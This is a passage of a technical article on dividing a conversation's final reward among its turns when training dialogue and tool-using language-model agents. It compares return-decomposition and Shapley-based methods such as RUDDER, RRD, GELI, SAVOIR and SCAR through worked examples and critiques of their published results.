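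The analogy between turns and workers works well for single-turn optimisation, where training strengthens whatever raises a turn's own credit, just as a self-interested worker does whatever raises their own pay, and ignores any benefit to later turns. Difference rewards also have a weakness that teams share. If a phone has two faults and each repair subtracts 0.1 from the reward, an agent that makes neither repair gains nothing from fixing just one fault. Each repair then has a difference reward of −0.1, so the agent may never discover that making both would earn 0.8. The policy gradient can get stuck at the same point unless the agent occasionally tries both repairs together.

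Turns differ from workers in other respects. Holmström's employer sees only the output, while a developer can read the whole transcript and give different credits to asking a question and to not asking it, as in the table of optimal credits above. Credit is also not money, so no outsider has to cover the difference when credits exceed the outcome. And because one policy produces all the turns, they have no separate interests, so there is no free riding to prevent when training counts the rewards of the whole conversation.

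## What does a reward model learn when its scores must sum to the outcome?

Arjona-Medina and colleagues proved that moving reward between turns leaves the best policy unchanged if every conversation keeps its total. To use this result, a developer needs a rule that also scores the turns of new conversations. The usual approach, called return decomposition, is to train a reward model on past conversations and their outcomes, and to require its scores for each conversation to add up to the outcome. This guarantees less than one might expect from the theorem, because many different sets of scores can produce the same totals.

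### One equation per conversation

Write r(hₜ, aₜ) for the reward model's score for the response aₜ after the history hₜ. Training minimises the squared difference between the outcome and the sum of the scores, averaged over the logged trajectories D:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim D}\Big[\Big(R(\tau) - \sum_t r(h_t, a_t)\Big)^2\Big]$$

The loss sets a target only for the sum of the scores, so a conversation of 100 turns supplies one equation for 100 scores. In *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021) call the problem ill-posed for this reason, and warn that some solutions fit the totals well but do little to guide a policy. The loss works best when the outcome really is a sum, such as the distance a robot runs or the number of products a factory makes. Given enough varied data, the scores should then approach the true reward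 for each step.

Suppose a company's logs contain only two kinds of support conversation. In one, the agent asked its question and gave a fix, and the expected outcome was 0.9. In the other, it did neither, and the outcome was 0. If an omitted turn scores zero, any pair of scores for the question and the fix that sums to 0.9 minimizes the loss. More logs of the same two kinds would not rule out any of these pairs.

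The choice matters once the policy tries something that isn't in the logs. Suppose each of the two turns costs 0.4, perhaps in the customer's time. Doing both is then worth 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, a fix alone is worth −0.1, and a question alone is worth −0.3. Here is what an agent learns if it maximises the total of the scores minus the costs:

| Question's score | Fix's score | Agent learns to | Predicted value | True value |
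|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | ask and stop | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | ask and fix | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0.9 | fix without asking | 0.5 | −0.1 |

All three reward models have the same loss on the logs. The theorem about moving rewards doesn't apply to the first and last rows, because it requires correct totals in every possible conversation, including those the company never logged.

### Choosing the flattest split

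If the data don't determine how to split the outcome across turns, the split depends on the method. Iterative Relative Credit Refinement (IRCR), which Tanmay Gangwani and colleagues published in 2020, treats all steps of a trajectory as equally responsible. As Ren and colleagues describe it, a step's reward is the average outcome of all logged trajectories that contain the step. In the company's logs, the question and the fix each get 0.9, or 0.45 if we divide by the number of turns.

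Even after this division, IRCR's rewards usually don't sum to the outcome, because they are averages over trajectories. If all four combinations of question and fix are equally common, the average outcome is 0.5 for conversations with the question and 0.6 for conversations with the fix. A conversation with both gets half of each, or 0.25 + 0.3 = 0.55, although its expected outcome is 0.9.

Ren and colleagues' own method, randomized return decomposition (RRD), began as a way to save computation. Scoring every step of a long trajectory for each update is expensive, so RRD scores a random sample of K steps out of T, multiplies their sum by T/K, and compares the result with the outcome. Sampling also changes what the model learns. Ren and colleagues prove that the new loss equals the old one plus a penalty on uneven scores:

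$$L_{\text{RRD}} = L + \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim D}\Big[\,T^2 \cdot \frac{1}{K}\Big(1 - \frac{K-1}{T-1}\Big)\cdot \text{Var}(r)\Big]$$

Var(r) is the variance of the scores within one trajectory. With two turns and one of them sampled, the method predicts the outcome as twice the question's score half the time and twice the fix's score the other half. The penalty is then the squared difference between the two scores. In the company's logs, this penalty selects scores of 0.45 and 0.45, the only perfect fit in which the two are equal. The penalty disappears if the sample includes every step. If the sample includes a single step, RRD reproduces IRCR's averages, divided by the number of steps.

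Ren and colleagues tested RRD, with a sample of 64 steps, on simulated robots that learn to walk or run for up to 1,000 steps and receive a single score at the end. RRD generally learned faster and ended with better policies than IRCR and RUDDER, Arjona-Medina and colleagues' method. A version of RRD without the penalty did worse on most tasks, so a preference for even scores can help.

These experiments are weak evidence about conversations, however. Ren and colleagues hid the simulator's ordinary reward for each step and used the sum of those rewards as the final score. The score was therefore a sum of per-step rewards by construction, and the experiments show only how well each method recovers those rewards.

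### A question worth 0.35 everywhere

More varied logs remove the first problem but expose another. Suppose all four combinations are equally common, and the reward model gives each response a fixed score whatever came before it. It has one score for asking, one for not asking, one for fixing and one for not fixing. The best fit is:

| Conversation | Expected outcome | Sum of scores | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
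| Neither | 0 | −0.125 | −0.125 |
| Question only | 0.1 | 0.225 | +0.125 |
| Fix only | 0.3 | 0.425 | +0.125 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.775 | −0.125 |

In this fit, asking scores 0.35 more than not asking, whether or not a fix follows. The question actually adds 0.1 without a fix and 0.6 with one, so the model overvalues asking when no fix follows and undervalues it when one does. If asking carries a penalty of 0.2, an agent that never offers a fix still learns to ask. If the penalty is 0.4, an agent that always offers a fix learns to stop asking, although the question would have added more than the penalty took away.

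The reward model scores a fix 0.55 higher than no fix whether or not the question was asked, but a fix actually adds 0.3 without the question and 0.8 with it. The model therefore overrates a fix made without the question. With a penalty of 0.4 per turn, that conversation has the highest predicted value, 0.425 − 0.4 = 0.025. Its true value is −0.1, which is worse than doing nothing. The correct choice is to ask the question and then fix, but its predicted value is −0.025. Counting later rewards doesn't correct this error, because the predicted totals are wrong.

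These scores also depend on how the agent in the logs behaved. If it gave a fix in a share q of conversations, equally often whether or not it had asked the question, the best fit gives the question a score of 0.1 + 0.5q. That score is 0.2 when q is 0.2 and 0.55 when q is 0.9. Two companies with identical customers could therefore train reward models that score questions differently because their old agents gave fixes at different rates.

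With more than two turns, a least-squares fit to equally common combinations gives each turn its Banzhaf value, since both weight all subsets equally. In the earlier example with a line reset and two versions of the restart instruction, the three turns' fitted scores would add up to 1.25, while the true difference between a conversation with all three turns and one with none is 1. A loss designed to make scores add up can therefore produce credits that don't sum to the total, because it fits all combinations at once.

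### Scores that take the past into account

We can remove the error by letting a score depend on the history, so that a fix after a question is a different event from a blind fix. Let x be the score for asking and y the score for not asking. The remaining scores follow from the outcomes:

- after a question, a fix scores 0.9 − x and no fix scores 0.1 − x
- without a question, a fix scores 0.3 − y and no fix scores −y

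All four sums are now exact, and the value of a fix is correct in both situations, 0.8 after a question and 0.3 without one. But x and y can be anything, so even complete logs and a perfect fit don't determine how credit is split between earlier and later turns.

As with any exact split, x and y don't matter if training counts later rewards. Under single-turn optimisation, the agent learns only from x − y, which the loss does not constrain. A reward model could set both to zero and assign the entire outcome to the last turn. The question would then receive no reward, and an agent that faced any penalty for asking would stop asking.

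Arjona-Medina and colleagues describe a closely related problem, which they call explaining away. Later states often contain traces of what caused the outcome, so a model can predict the outcome from those traces and miss the earlier action that mattered. A language model's input is an extreme case because, at the last turn, it contains the entire conversation.

RUDDER determines x and y by predicting the final outcome at every step. The predictor is an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a memory. Each step's reward is the change in the prediction since the previous step. To limit explaining away, the network receives the differences between consecutive steps instead of complete states. At the end, RUDDER adds a correction equal to the part of the outcome the predictions missed.

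The four equally common conversations are those of the earlier half-and-half agent, so perfect predictions give the first turn 0.5 for asking and 0.15 for not asking. The second turn gets its advantage, which is +0.4 or −0.4 after a question and +0.15 or −0.15 without one, depending on whether the agent gives a fix. The table shows how much more each response scores than leaving it out:

| Reward model | Question | Fix after a question | Fix without a question |
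|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, ignoring history | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| RRD with one sampled turn, ignoring history | 0.175 | 0.275 | 0.275 |
| RUDDER with perfect predictions | 0.35 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Whole outcome on the last turn | 0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

RUDDER values the fix correctly but scores the question at 0.35 again. Under single-turn optimisation, that score is too low for an agent that always makes the fix, until the predictor has learned from that agent's conversations.

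The correction at the end makes RUDDER's rewards sum to the outcome even when its predictions are poor, so an exact sum isn't evidence that the credit is sensible. If the prediction rises from 0.5 to 0.7 during small talk and then falls back, one turn gets +0.2 and the next gets −0.2, though neither changed anything. Arjona-Medina and colleagues acknowledge that their method can introduce such spurious rewards. They prefer an LSTM partly because its predictions tend to stay the same until it stores something new.

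One test of RUDDER involves two complementary actions. An agent makes 20 moves on a grid, but only the first two affect the reward. Going up and then right gives a reward of −50 at once and 150 at the end, while any other start gives 50 at once. RUDDER learned the better pair much faster than methods that add shaping rewards, and its lead grew as the final reward was delayed longer. The results were closer on 52 Atari games, where RUDDER had a higher average score than a standard algorithm at the end of training in 29 games and a lower one in 23.

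*Diaster*, the method of Lin, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward*, replaces the prediction at every step with a simpler requirement. It proceeds as follows:

1. Cut a logged trajectory in two at a random point.
2. Train a network to score each part so that the two scores sum to the outcome. Some cuts fall before the first step, so the score for a whole trajectory must also match its outcome.
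3. Take the score of the trajectory up to and including a step, and subtract the score of the trajectory just before that step.
4. Average these differences over all the histories that lead to the same state, and train a second network to reproduce the averages.

In the support example, the third step gives the same differences as RUDDER if the network scores the two parts separately. The fourth step can undo the gain if the state does not record whether the agent asked a question, because averaging then merges the fix after a question with the blind fix, and both are worth 0.55 again. If the state is the full transcript, averaging does not merge the two fixes because they occur in different states.

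Lin and colleagues used the same kind of robot tasks as Ren and colleagues, and the outcome was again a hidden sum. Diaster learned faster than RRD and IRCR in most of the seven tasks. In the four tasks where they compared different numbers of cuts, one or five cuts worked best and no cuts gave poor results. Cutting after every step, which is the ordinary least-squares method, also gave poor results even though the outcome was additive. Learning hundreds of scores from one number is evidently hard even without interactions.

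### Half an hour of talk and one rating

In *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation with Local Implicit Multimodal Feedback*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) applied return decomposition to human conversations. They used CANDOR, a collection of 1,656 video calls averaging 31 minutes. After each call, the participants rated how positive or negative they had felt. About three-quarters of the ratings were at least 70 out of 100.

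The reward model was a small language model that read the conversation so far and scored the next utterance. Lee and colleagues trained it on 500 conversations and held out 50 for testing. They tried RUDDER, IRCR and RRD, and then their own method, GELI, which also uses the listener's facial expressions. A classifier labels each turn 1 if the listener's expression is positive and 0 otherwise. GELI's loss is a weighted average of the error between the summed scores and the conversation's outcome and the error between each turn's score and its facial label. The video is needed only for training, because the finished reward model reads text.

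The second column below shows the squared error of the summed scores. The third shows how much higher the average score was for turns after which the listener looked pleased:

| Reward model | Squared error of the sum | Pleased minus not pleased |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicting the mean rating | 245.5 | 0 |
| IRCR | 394.0 | 0.008 |
| RUDDER | 285.7 | 0.003 |
| RRD | 172.2 | 0.007 |
| Facial signal only | 1,546.2 | 0.256 |
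| GELI (RRD and facial signal) | 176.9 | 0.063 |

RRD cut the squared error by 30%, reducing a typical error from about 16 points to 13. RUDDER and IRCR did worse than predicting the same rating for everyone. But RRD succeeded mostly at predicting totals. Its scores hardly varied from turn to turn (variance 0.023) and barely distinguished turns that pleased the listener from turns that didn't. Human annotators who read only the text could partly tell these apart, so the transcript contains some of the information that RRD missed.

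RRD's penalty on uneven scores probably contributed to the flatness. CANDOR conversations average about 159 turns, so with a sample of 32 turns, the formula above multiplies the variance of the scores by about 635. Raising the variance by 0.1 would therefore have to reduce the squared error of the sum by more than 60 to offset the penalty, and RRD's entire improvement over the mean was 73.

Adding the facial signal made the sum slightly less accurate but changed how the model divided it among the turns. The variance of the scores more than tripled, to 0.078, and pleasing turns scored noticeably higher. Two reward models with nearly the same error in the total can therefore give individual turns substantially different scores, as in the support example with its incomplete logs.

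Lee and colleagues then trained Llama 2, an open language model from 2023, to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Each reply's objective was its own score, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. This is single-turn optimisation, so the agent learned from the split and never from the sum. Crowd workers read part of a conversation with replies from several sources, and selected all the replies that met a given description. These are the percentages for four of the eight descriptions:

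| Source of the reply | Emotional connection | Positive feelings | Would talk to it again | Makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned Llama 2 | 30.7 | 26.7 | 28.0 | 80.3 |
| Trained on RRD scores | 21.3 | 16.3 | 11.3 | 69.0 |
| Trained on the facial signal only | 22.7 | 25.3 | 26.0 | 90.0 |
| Trained on GELI scores | 39.7 | 44.3 | 41.7 | 80.7 |

The agent trained on RRD scores did worse than the untuned model on all eight descriptions. In one sample, its reply was mostly filler words such as "like", "um" and "totally". Training rescaled the scores, which could have magnified tiny differences between them, even meaningless ones. On a second set of conversations, which GPT-3.5 wrote, the RRD agent's replies made sense 47% of the time, compared with 90% for the untuned model.

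GELI's agent did best on six of the eight descriptions. The facial signal alone gave mixed results, so the session rating seems to have contributed something that the faces didn't. This supports using the rating, but every method that used it divided it among the turns, so the results don't show that a sum was the best way to use it.

Lee and colleagues trained each reward model and each agent only once, so their margins of error, which come from different samples of replies, don't show how much the results would change if training were repeated. The human evaluation also measured preferences for single written replies rather than the original outcome, and those preferences may tell us little about how people would feel after half an hour of conversation. The real speakers' replies scored below the untuned model's on positive feelings, at 16.3%, perhaps because a transcribed "Uh huh. Yeah."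 looks poor next to a polished paragraph.

### Telling a language model what the scores must sum to

*Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback via Large Language Model Multimodal Reward Decomposition* (2025) presents *LLM-GELI*, a later system that drops the hand-made facial signal and uses a language model to divide the rating. The system gives the complete transcript and the final rating to o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. The prompt instructs the model to identify the utterances that mattered and give each a positive, negative or zero score, with the scores summing to the rating. A second version adds descriptions of the listener's voice, gaze and facial expression. A smaller reward model then learns to imitate o3-mini's scores from the text alone.

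This approach uses what a language model has learned about conversation to choose among the many possible splits. In *Latent Reward*, Qu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) also use a language model to redistribute an outcome, though not for dialogue. They argue that earlier methods produce ambiguous credit partly because those methods don't account for the several aspects of success.

LLM-GELI's reported squared error is 25.0 for the text version and 24.3 for the version with descriptions, far below RRD's 172.2. The paper defines this error for the smaller reward model, which doesn't see the conversation's rating. o3-mini had the rating in its prompt for every conversation it labelled, so a low error for its own scores would show only that it can divide a known number. The smaller model's low error would also mean little if it was measured on conversations that o3-mini had labelled for training,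 because those labels sum to the ratings and so reveal them.

An error of 25 on new conversations would be remarkable, because it would mean that a small model could use a transcript to explain about 90% of the variation in how positively people said they had felt. The comparison with RRD is also weak, because the errors for the older methods match Lee and colleagues' figures to the last digit, even though they held out 50 conversations and the new experiment held out 40. The drop from 172 to 25 is therefore poor evidence that the new scores are more accurate.

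The human evaluations don't share this problem, because they judge the agents' replies. For conversations from CANDOR, the percentages were:

| Source of the reply | Emotional connection | Positive feelings | Would talk to it again | Makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned Llama 2 | 20.7 | 22.0 | 16.3 | 94.3 |
| Trained on RRD scores | 2.7 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 69.0 |
| GELI | 27.0 | 25.7 | 23.3 | 87.0 |
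| LLM-GELI, text only | 23.7 | 25.3 | 20.0 | 93.7 |
| LLM-GELI with listener descriptions | 25.0 | 23.3 | 21.3 | 94.7 |

Both versions of LLM-GELI did far better than the agent trained on RRD scores, whose poor result matches the earlier finding. They did modestly better than the untuned model, and slightly worse than GELI on emotional connection and willingness to talk again. The main benefit of LLM-GELI is that nobody had to design a rule for interpreting faces.

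Results elsewhere were mixed. On conversations written by GPT-3.5, the text version did slightly worse than the untuned model on emotional connection (4.7% versus 6.0%) and on willingness to talk again. On emotional-support conversations, it did much better on positive feelings (35.0%, versus 17.0% for the untuned model and 14.9% for RRD). However, its replies made sense less often than the untuned model's. The researchers again trained each system only once, and they note that small changes in the prompt's wording can change the scores considerably.

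None of this shows that requiring the scores to sum to the outcome helped. The prompt always included that requirement, so we can't tell how o3-mini would have done if told to score each utterance freely. RRD's flat scores meet the requirement approximately, and o3-mini was instructed to meet it, but the agents trained on the two sets of scores differ enormously. Where the scores come from seems to matter much more than the fact that they add up.

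### Progress through a task

Agents that use software offer a more natural quantity to divide, because a partly finished task often looks partly finished. Wang, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *SPA-RL*, train a model to estimate how much each step contributes to completing the task. Zhang's survey describes the estimator as a small network that gives each intermediate state a progress score pₜ between 0 and 1. A step's credit is the increase in progress:

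$$c_t = p_t - p_{t-1}$$

The credits add up to the final progress minus the initial progress because the intermediate scores cancel, as in RUDDER. If an agent has to find a mug, clean it and put it on a shelf, the progress scores after each step might be 0.3, 0.7 and 1, so the steps earn 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. How the credit is divided depends on the model that estimates progress. A model that scored progress at 0.6 after the agent found the mug would give that step twice the credit, but the total would still be 1.

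Wang and colleagues combine this credit with a separate signal for whether the environment could execute the action. On one online shopping benchmark and two household-task benchmarks, SPA-RL improved the success rate by an average of 2.5% over the best earlier method, and the share of executable actions by 1.9%. The training reward contained both signals, so the gains can't be attributed to progress credit alone, let alone to the requirement that this credit sum to the outcome.

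Some recent systems keep the outcome as a separate reward and add step credit to it. *T2SPO* (2026) compares an agent's steps with past successful trajectories and estimates how far the agent is from success. Its estimator is an existing prediction model for tabular data that needs no further training and improves as new examples arrive. *T2SPO* reports higher success than GRPO on the shopping benchmark and on one of the household benchmarks. *AgentEvolver* (2025) has a language model label each step good or bad, converts the labels to +1 and −1, and combines them with the outcome reward after rescaling. Ten good steps would sum to 10 before rescaling, whether or not the task succeeded. These methods don't have to divide the outcome correctly, but they lose the guarantee that comes with preserving the total.

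### Learned outcomes that are not plain sums

Han, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Delayed Rewards*, study rewards that arrive only after several steps and may depend on all of them. They replace additivity with a weaker condition called past invariance. Under this condition, if one continuation is better than another after some past, it must be better after every past of the same length from which both are possible.

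The support example meets this condition without being additive. A fix is better than no fix whether it follows a question (0.9 to 0.1) or not (0.3 to 0). The earlier example with an apology violates the condition because the better way to continue depends on whether the first answer was right. Penalties can also violate it. If giving a fix carries a penalty of 0.4, it is worth giving after a question, where it adds 0.8, but not otherwise, where it adds only 0.3.

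Han and colleagues estimate an action's value as the sum of two terms, one for the history and one for the current state and action. Only the second affects which action the policy prefers, which makes training more stable. But the difference in estimated value between fixing and not fixing then can't depend on the history unless the current state records it. When costs are included, the method could therefore recommend the same blind guess as the reward model that ignored history.

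*Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) drops the assumption that people judge each step on its own. It treats a trajectory as a bag of steps, with one label for the whole bag, and extends reward models to capture how a person's judgement of one step depends on others.

Tang, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Simple Sum of Delayed Rewards*, address the concern that people give extra weight to a few critical moments. Their model predicts the outcome as a weighted sum:

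$$R(\tau) \approx \sum_t w_t(\tau)\, r(h_t, a_t)$$

Each score can depend on the history, and an attention mechanism weights the scores by comparing the steps of a trajectory with one another. The same score can therefore count for a lot in one conversation and little in another, which a plain sum of fixed turn values cannot represent. Tang and colleagues point out that earlier methods usually weight all steps equally.

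Suppose a customer's rating is 0.7 times the quality of the worst turn plus 0.3 times the quality of the last one. This outcome is not additive, but we can still assign credit that adds up by giving each turn its weighted score. In a conversation with qualities of 2, 8 and 8, the turns get 1.4, 0 and 2.4, which sum to the rating of 3.8. If the second turn had a quality of 1 instead, it would become the worst, and the credits would be 0, 0.7 and 2.4, for a rating of 3.1. The first turn would lose all its credit even though its own quality had not changed.

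The worse second turn lowers the rating by 0.7 but raises its own credit by 0.7, because it takes over the weight that the first turn had. Its return-to-go also rises, from 2.4 to 3.1. An agent trained on return-to-go or with single-turn optimisation would therefore learn to follow a bad turn with a worse one, even though the credits sum correctly in both conversations. Training every turn on the full predicted rating would avoid this but add noise.

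## What happened when language models were trained on Shapley credit?

Several research groups have trained models on credit that they call Shapley values. *SAVOIR*, a 2026 system, applies the idea most directly to conversation, treating each utterance as a player. It builds on an earlier system in which a language model judges how much each utterance mattered.

### Asking a language model who earned the score

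Both systems use SOTOPIA, a simulated environment where two language models play characters with private goals. One character might want to sell furniture for more than $172.50, while the other wants a bargain. After the conversation, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scores from 0 to 10 how well each character achieved their goal. It also scores other qualities, such as whether the relationship improved and what the character learned. There are 90 test scenarios, 14 of which form a hard set.

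Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *SOTOPIA-RL*, gave GPT-4o complete conversations and asked how important each utterance was. If G is the conversation's score and Aₜ is the importance of utterance t, on a scale from 0 to 1, the utterance's credit is

$$r_t = G \cdot A_t$$

These credits don't have to sum to the conversation's score, G. If G is 9 and three utterances each have an importance of 1, their credits sum to 27. Yu and colleagues computed credits separately for the goal, the relationship and knowledge, then averaged them. They trained a reward model to predict the credits from the conversation so far, and used GRPO to train an agent with 7 billion parameters to write utterances with high predicted credit. The reward for each utterance is only its own predicted credit, so this is single-turn optimisation.

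Training on GPT-4o's credits improved the agent only when GPT-4o had seen the whole conversation before assigning them. The agent first learned to imitate GPT-4o's conversations, which gave it a goal score of 6.76 on the hard set. Credits based on the whole conversation raised the score to 7.81, while credits assigned without seeing the rest of the conversation left it at 6.69. GPT-4o's credits also roughly matched human judgement. On 20 conversations, they correlated at 0.64 to 0.77 with the credits of four annotators, which correlated at 0.72 to 0.93 with one another.

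*SAVOIR* objects that GPT-4o's judgements are not guaranteed to be fair, and that they credit an utterance for what it did in one conversation, when it may have opened up better possibilities that nobody pursued.

### Simulating conversations with missing utterances

*SAVOIR* computes credit as follows:

1. Choose a subset S of the agent's utterances.
2. Rebuild the conversation with only those utterances and the partner's replies to them.
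3. Let the agent and a simulated partner continue from there until the conversation ends. Do this twice and average the scores to get v(S). (The score is a weighted average of goal, relationship and knowledge.)
4. Repeat this for up to 200 subsets and estimate the Shapley values by regression.
5. Rescale the values in each conversation to run from 0 to 10.
6. Train a reward model to predict the rescaled values from the conversation so far, then train the agent with GRPO.

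KernelSHAP, the regression method in the fourth step, fits the additive approximation to v described earlier that matches the total exactly, so the estimated credits satisfy the efficiency axiom.

Because the agent keeps talking in the third step, v(∅) is what it would score if it started over. If a good offer is missing from its history, the agent can make a similar one in the continuation. An utterance therefore earns a lot of credit only if the agent would have struggled to make up for losing it.

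In the paper's worked example, Mia wants to finish a video game while Benjamin wants help with a speech. Mia states her wish, offers help in return, improves the offer by promising a detailed outline in five minutes, and closes the deal. The score is 5.0 with none of these utterances and 8.0 with all four. The improved offer alone gives 7.5, and the other three give 6.8. The estimated credits are 0.4, 0.8, 1.5 and 0.3, which sum to the gain of 3.0.

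### The sum disappears before training

The rescaling in the fifth step subtracts the lowest credit in the conversation from every credit, divides by the range, and multiplies by 10:

$$\hat\phi_i = 10 \cdot \frac{\phi_i - \min_j \phi_j}{\max_j \phi_j - \min_j \phi_j}$$

Mia's credits become 0.83, 4.17, 10 and 0. They now sum to 15, a number that has nothing to do with the outcome. Other conversations can have the same labels and very different results:

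| Conversation | Credits before rescaling | Sum | Labels for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia's | 0.4, 0.8, 1.5, 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.83, 4.17, 10, 0 |
| One that barely helped | 0.04, 0.08, 0.15, 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.83, 4.17, 10, 0 |
| One that went badly | −1.1, −0.7, 0, −1.2 | −3.0 | 0.83, 4.17, 10, 0 |

In the bottom row, Mia would have ended with a score of 2.0 instead of 8.0. Her third utterance achieved nothing, but it gets the top label because the others did harm. Her closing line in the original conversation helped slightly but gets 0, the same label as the most harmful line in the bottom row. The method labels each utterance relative to the others in its conversation, so a mediocre utterance can get a higher label when the others are worse.

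The rescaling also magnifies noise. Each v(S) comes from only two simulated continuations, so the estimated credits will differ somewhat by chance even when all utterances contributed equally. The rescaling then stretches these differences over the full range from 0 to 10.

In the running example, the question's Shapley value of 0.35 becomes 0 and the fix's value of 0.55 becomes 10. Any rule that ranks the fix above the question would produce the same labels, including leave-one-out credit and credit by order of appearance. In the earlier conversation with a line reset and two restart instructions, the Shapley, Banzhaf and leave-one-out credits differ, but all three become 10 for the reset and 0 for each restart instruction.

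With more turns, the rules can still produce different labels, because the labels keep the relative spacing of the credits. Efficiency helps single out the Shapley value, so it can affect this spacing. But doubling every credit in a conversation, or adding 5 to each, wouldn't change what the reward model learns. *SAVOIR*'s results therefore can't show whether training benefits from credits that sum to the outcome.

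### How much did the credit help?

The main ablation tests the agents on the 14 hard scenarios with GPT-4o as the partner:

| Credit | Goal score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o's judgement (Sotopia-RL) | 6.68 |
| Simulated value only | 6.89 |
| Shapley only | 6.96 |
| Both | 7.18 |

"Simulated value only" gives each utterance v({i}), the score after a history containing only that utterance and its reply. Apart from a constant, this is the utterance's effect on its own, which is one of the semivalues from Dubey and colleagues' theorem. The two methods therefore apply different rules to the same game, and the gain from 6.89 to 7.18 with Shapley credit suggests that an utterance's effect alongside other utterances matters. However, v({i}) depends on only two simulated continuations, while each Shapley value uses the simulations for all sampled subsets, so the Shapley credits may have worked better simply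 because they were less noisy.

The "Shapley only" condition isn't well defined as described. It replaces the simulated v(S) with the final score of the full conversation, so every subset has the same value, adding an utterance changes nothing, and every credit is zero. If v(∅) is set to zero instead, all utterances get equal credit. In both cases the highest and lowest credits are the same, so the rescaling formula divides zero by zero. The researchers must have done something else to get 6.96, perhaps scoring the shortened transcripts directly. Without knowing what they did, we can't use this row to separate the effect of Shapley credit from that of simulation.

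The baseline is also uncertain. The score of 6.68 comes from the *SAVOIR* team's reproduction of Sotopia-RL. Yu and colleagues reported 7.17 for the same test, and 7.39 in another table of the same paper. These three figures differ by as much as the effects in the ablation, and 7.18 is no real improvement on 7.17. Changing how the score weights goal, relationship and knowledge also changed the full system's result, which fell as low as 6.98.

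On all 90 scenarios, with each agent talking to itself, the *SAVOIR* paper reports 8.43 for its own agent and 7.80 for Sotopia-RL. But 7.80 is the score Yu and colleagues give for their imitation agent before reinforcement learning, and the reported average over all dimensions also matches that agent's. Their trained agent scored 8.57, though its partner was the imitation agent. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the partner on the hard set, *SAVOIR*'s lead was only 0.10 points, 6.64 to 6.54.

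Human evaluation is more favourable to *SAVOIR*. Five experts rated how strategic the responses were in the 14 hard scenarios on a scale from 1 to 5. *SAVOIR* averaged 4.06 and Sotopia-RL 3.41. The experts also compared the scores that the two reward models gave to individual utterances, and found *SAVOIR*'s fairer in 67.1% of comparisons and Sotopia-RL's in 15.7%. Agreement between the experts was moderate. Their instructions defined fair credit as higher scores for utterances that contributed more, so they judged relative credit, not whether the scores added up to the right total.

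This is reasonable evidence that simulation produces credit that people find sensible. It is also stronger evidence than small differences in GPT-4o's scores, which don't always reflect differences that people notice. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, adding relationship and knowledge to the goal credit raised GPT-4o's score from 7.21 to 7.81, but human scores rose only from 5.80 to 5.89. The average utterance also grew from 52 to 77 words, and GPT-4o may have favoured the longer ones.

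### Other systems with Shapley in the name

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) presents SHARP, which trains a planner that assigns subtasks to workers. All of them are the same language model with different instructions. A worker's credit is

$$\text{credit}_m = R(\text{all agents}) - R(\text{all agents except } m)$$

where R is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The paper calls this an approximation of the Shapley value, but it is leave-one-out credit. The planner gets a multiple of the workers' average positive credit on top. SHARP then adds a reward for the final answer and one for valid use of software tools, and rescales the result for each agent. The credits therefore don't sum to the outcome at any stage.

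SHARP still had the best average score on four question-answering benchmarks, with 32.56 against 30.81 for the strongest competitor. On one benchmark, accuracy was 47.00% without this credit, 47.60% with credit for the planner only, 48.00% with credit for workers only and 50.76% with both. Leave-one-out credit can therefore be useful even though it doesn't add up to a fixed total. But about 83% of the trained system's calls to workers received zero credit. The paper suggests that many of these calls were redundant or neutral. Leave-one-out credit can't distinguish a useless worker from one whose good work another worker duplicated.

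*SSVPO*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, applies Shapley credit to steps of mathematical reasoning. It rearranges the steps into alternative chains, averages what each step adds, and can shorten the reasoning by removing steps with zero credit. If the averages are taken over complete orderings of the steps, the credits sum to the gain from the whole chain. However, SSVPO subtracts these credits as a baseline when it computes advantages, and the advantages need not sum to the outcome. SSVPO raised accuracy by up to 11.6% and cut reasoning length by up to 18.1%.

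Yang and colleagues' 2025 proposal for teams of language models uses Shapley shares only when the team succeeds. When the team fails, the method assigns blame to the first error and rewards attempts to repair that error. The credits therefore add up to the outcome after a success but not after a failure. The proposal is theoretical and includes no training results.

It makes sense to treat failures differently because Shapley credit can assign little blame to the error that caused one. In the earlier example, an agent handles nine turns well and then cancels the customer's order by mistake. If success requires all nine good turns and no cancellation, the outcome is 0. The Shapley credits must then sum to 0, so credit for other turns has to balance any blame for the error. The error changes the outcome only when it comes after all nine good turns, which happens in one tenth of the possible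 orderings. Its credit is therefore −0.1, and each good turn gets about +0.01. Blaming the first error gives a much clearer signal, but it has the same weaknesses as searching for a single decisive mistake.

### Systems that keep the total

*SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides a single response into spans, which can be words, phrases or sentences. The value v(S) is a reward model's score for the response when the spans outside S are replaced with blanks. To save computation, *SCAR* groups neighbouring spans and treats most groups as single players, an approximation known as the Owen value. Each span receives its credit when the policy finishes writing it. The credits sum to the reward model's score for the full response, and the total reward used in training equals that score, apart from a separate penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

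The main comparison is with standard training, which puts the whole score on the last token, and with an equal split over all tokens:

| Task | Whole score at the end | Equal split | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Following instructions | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

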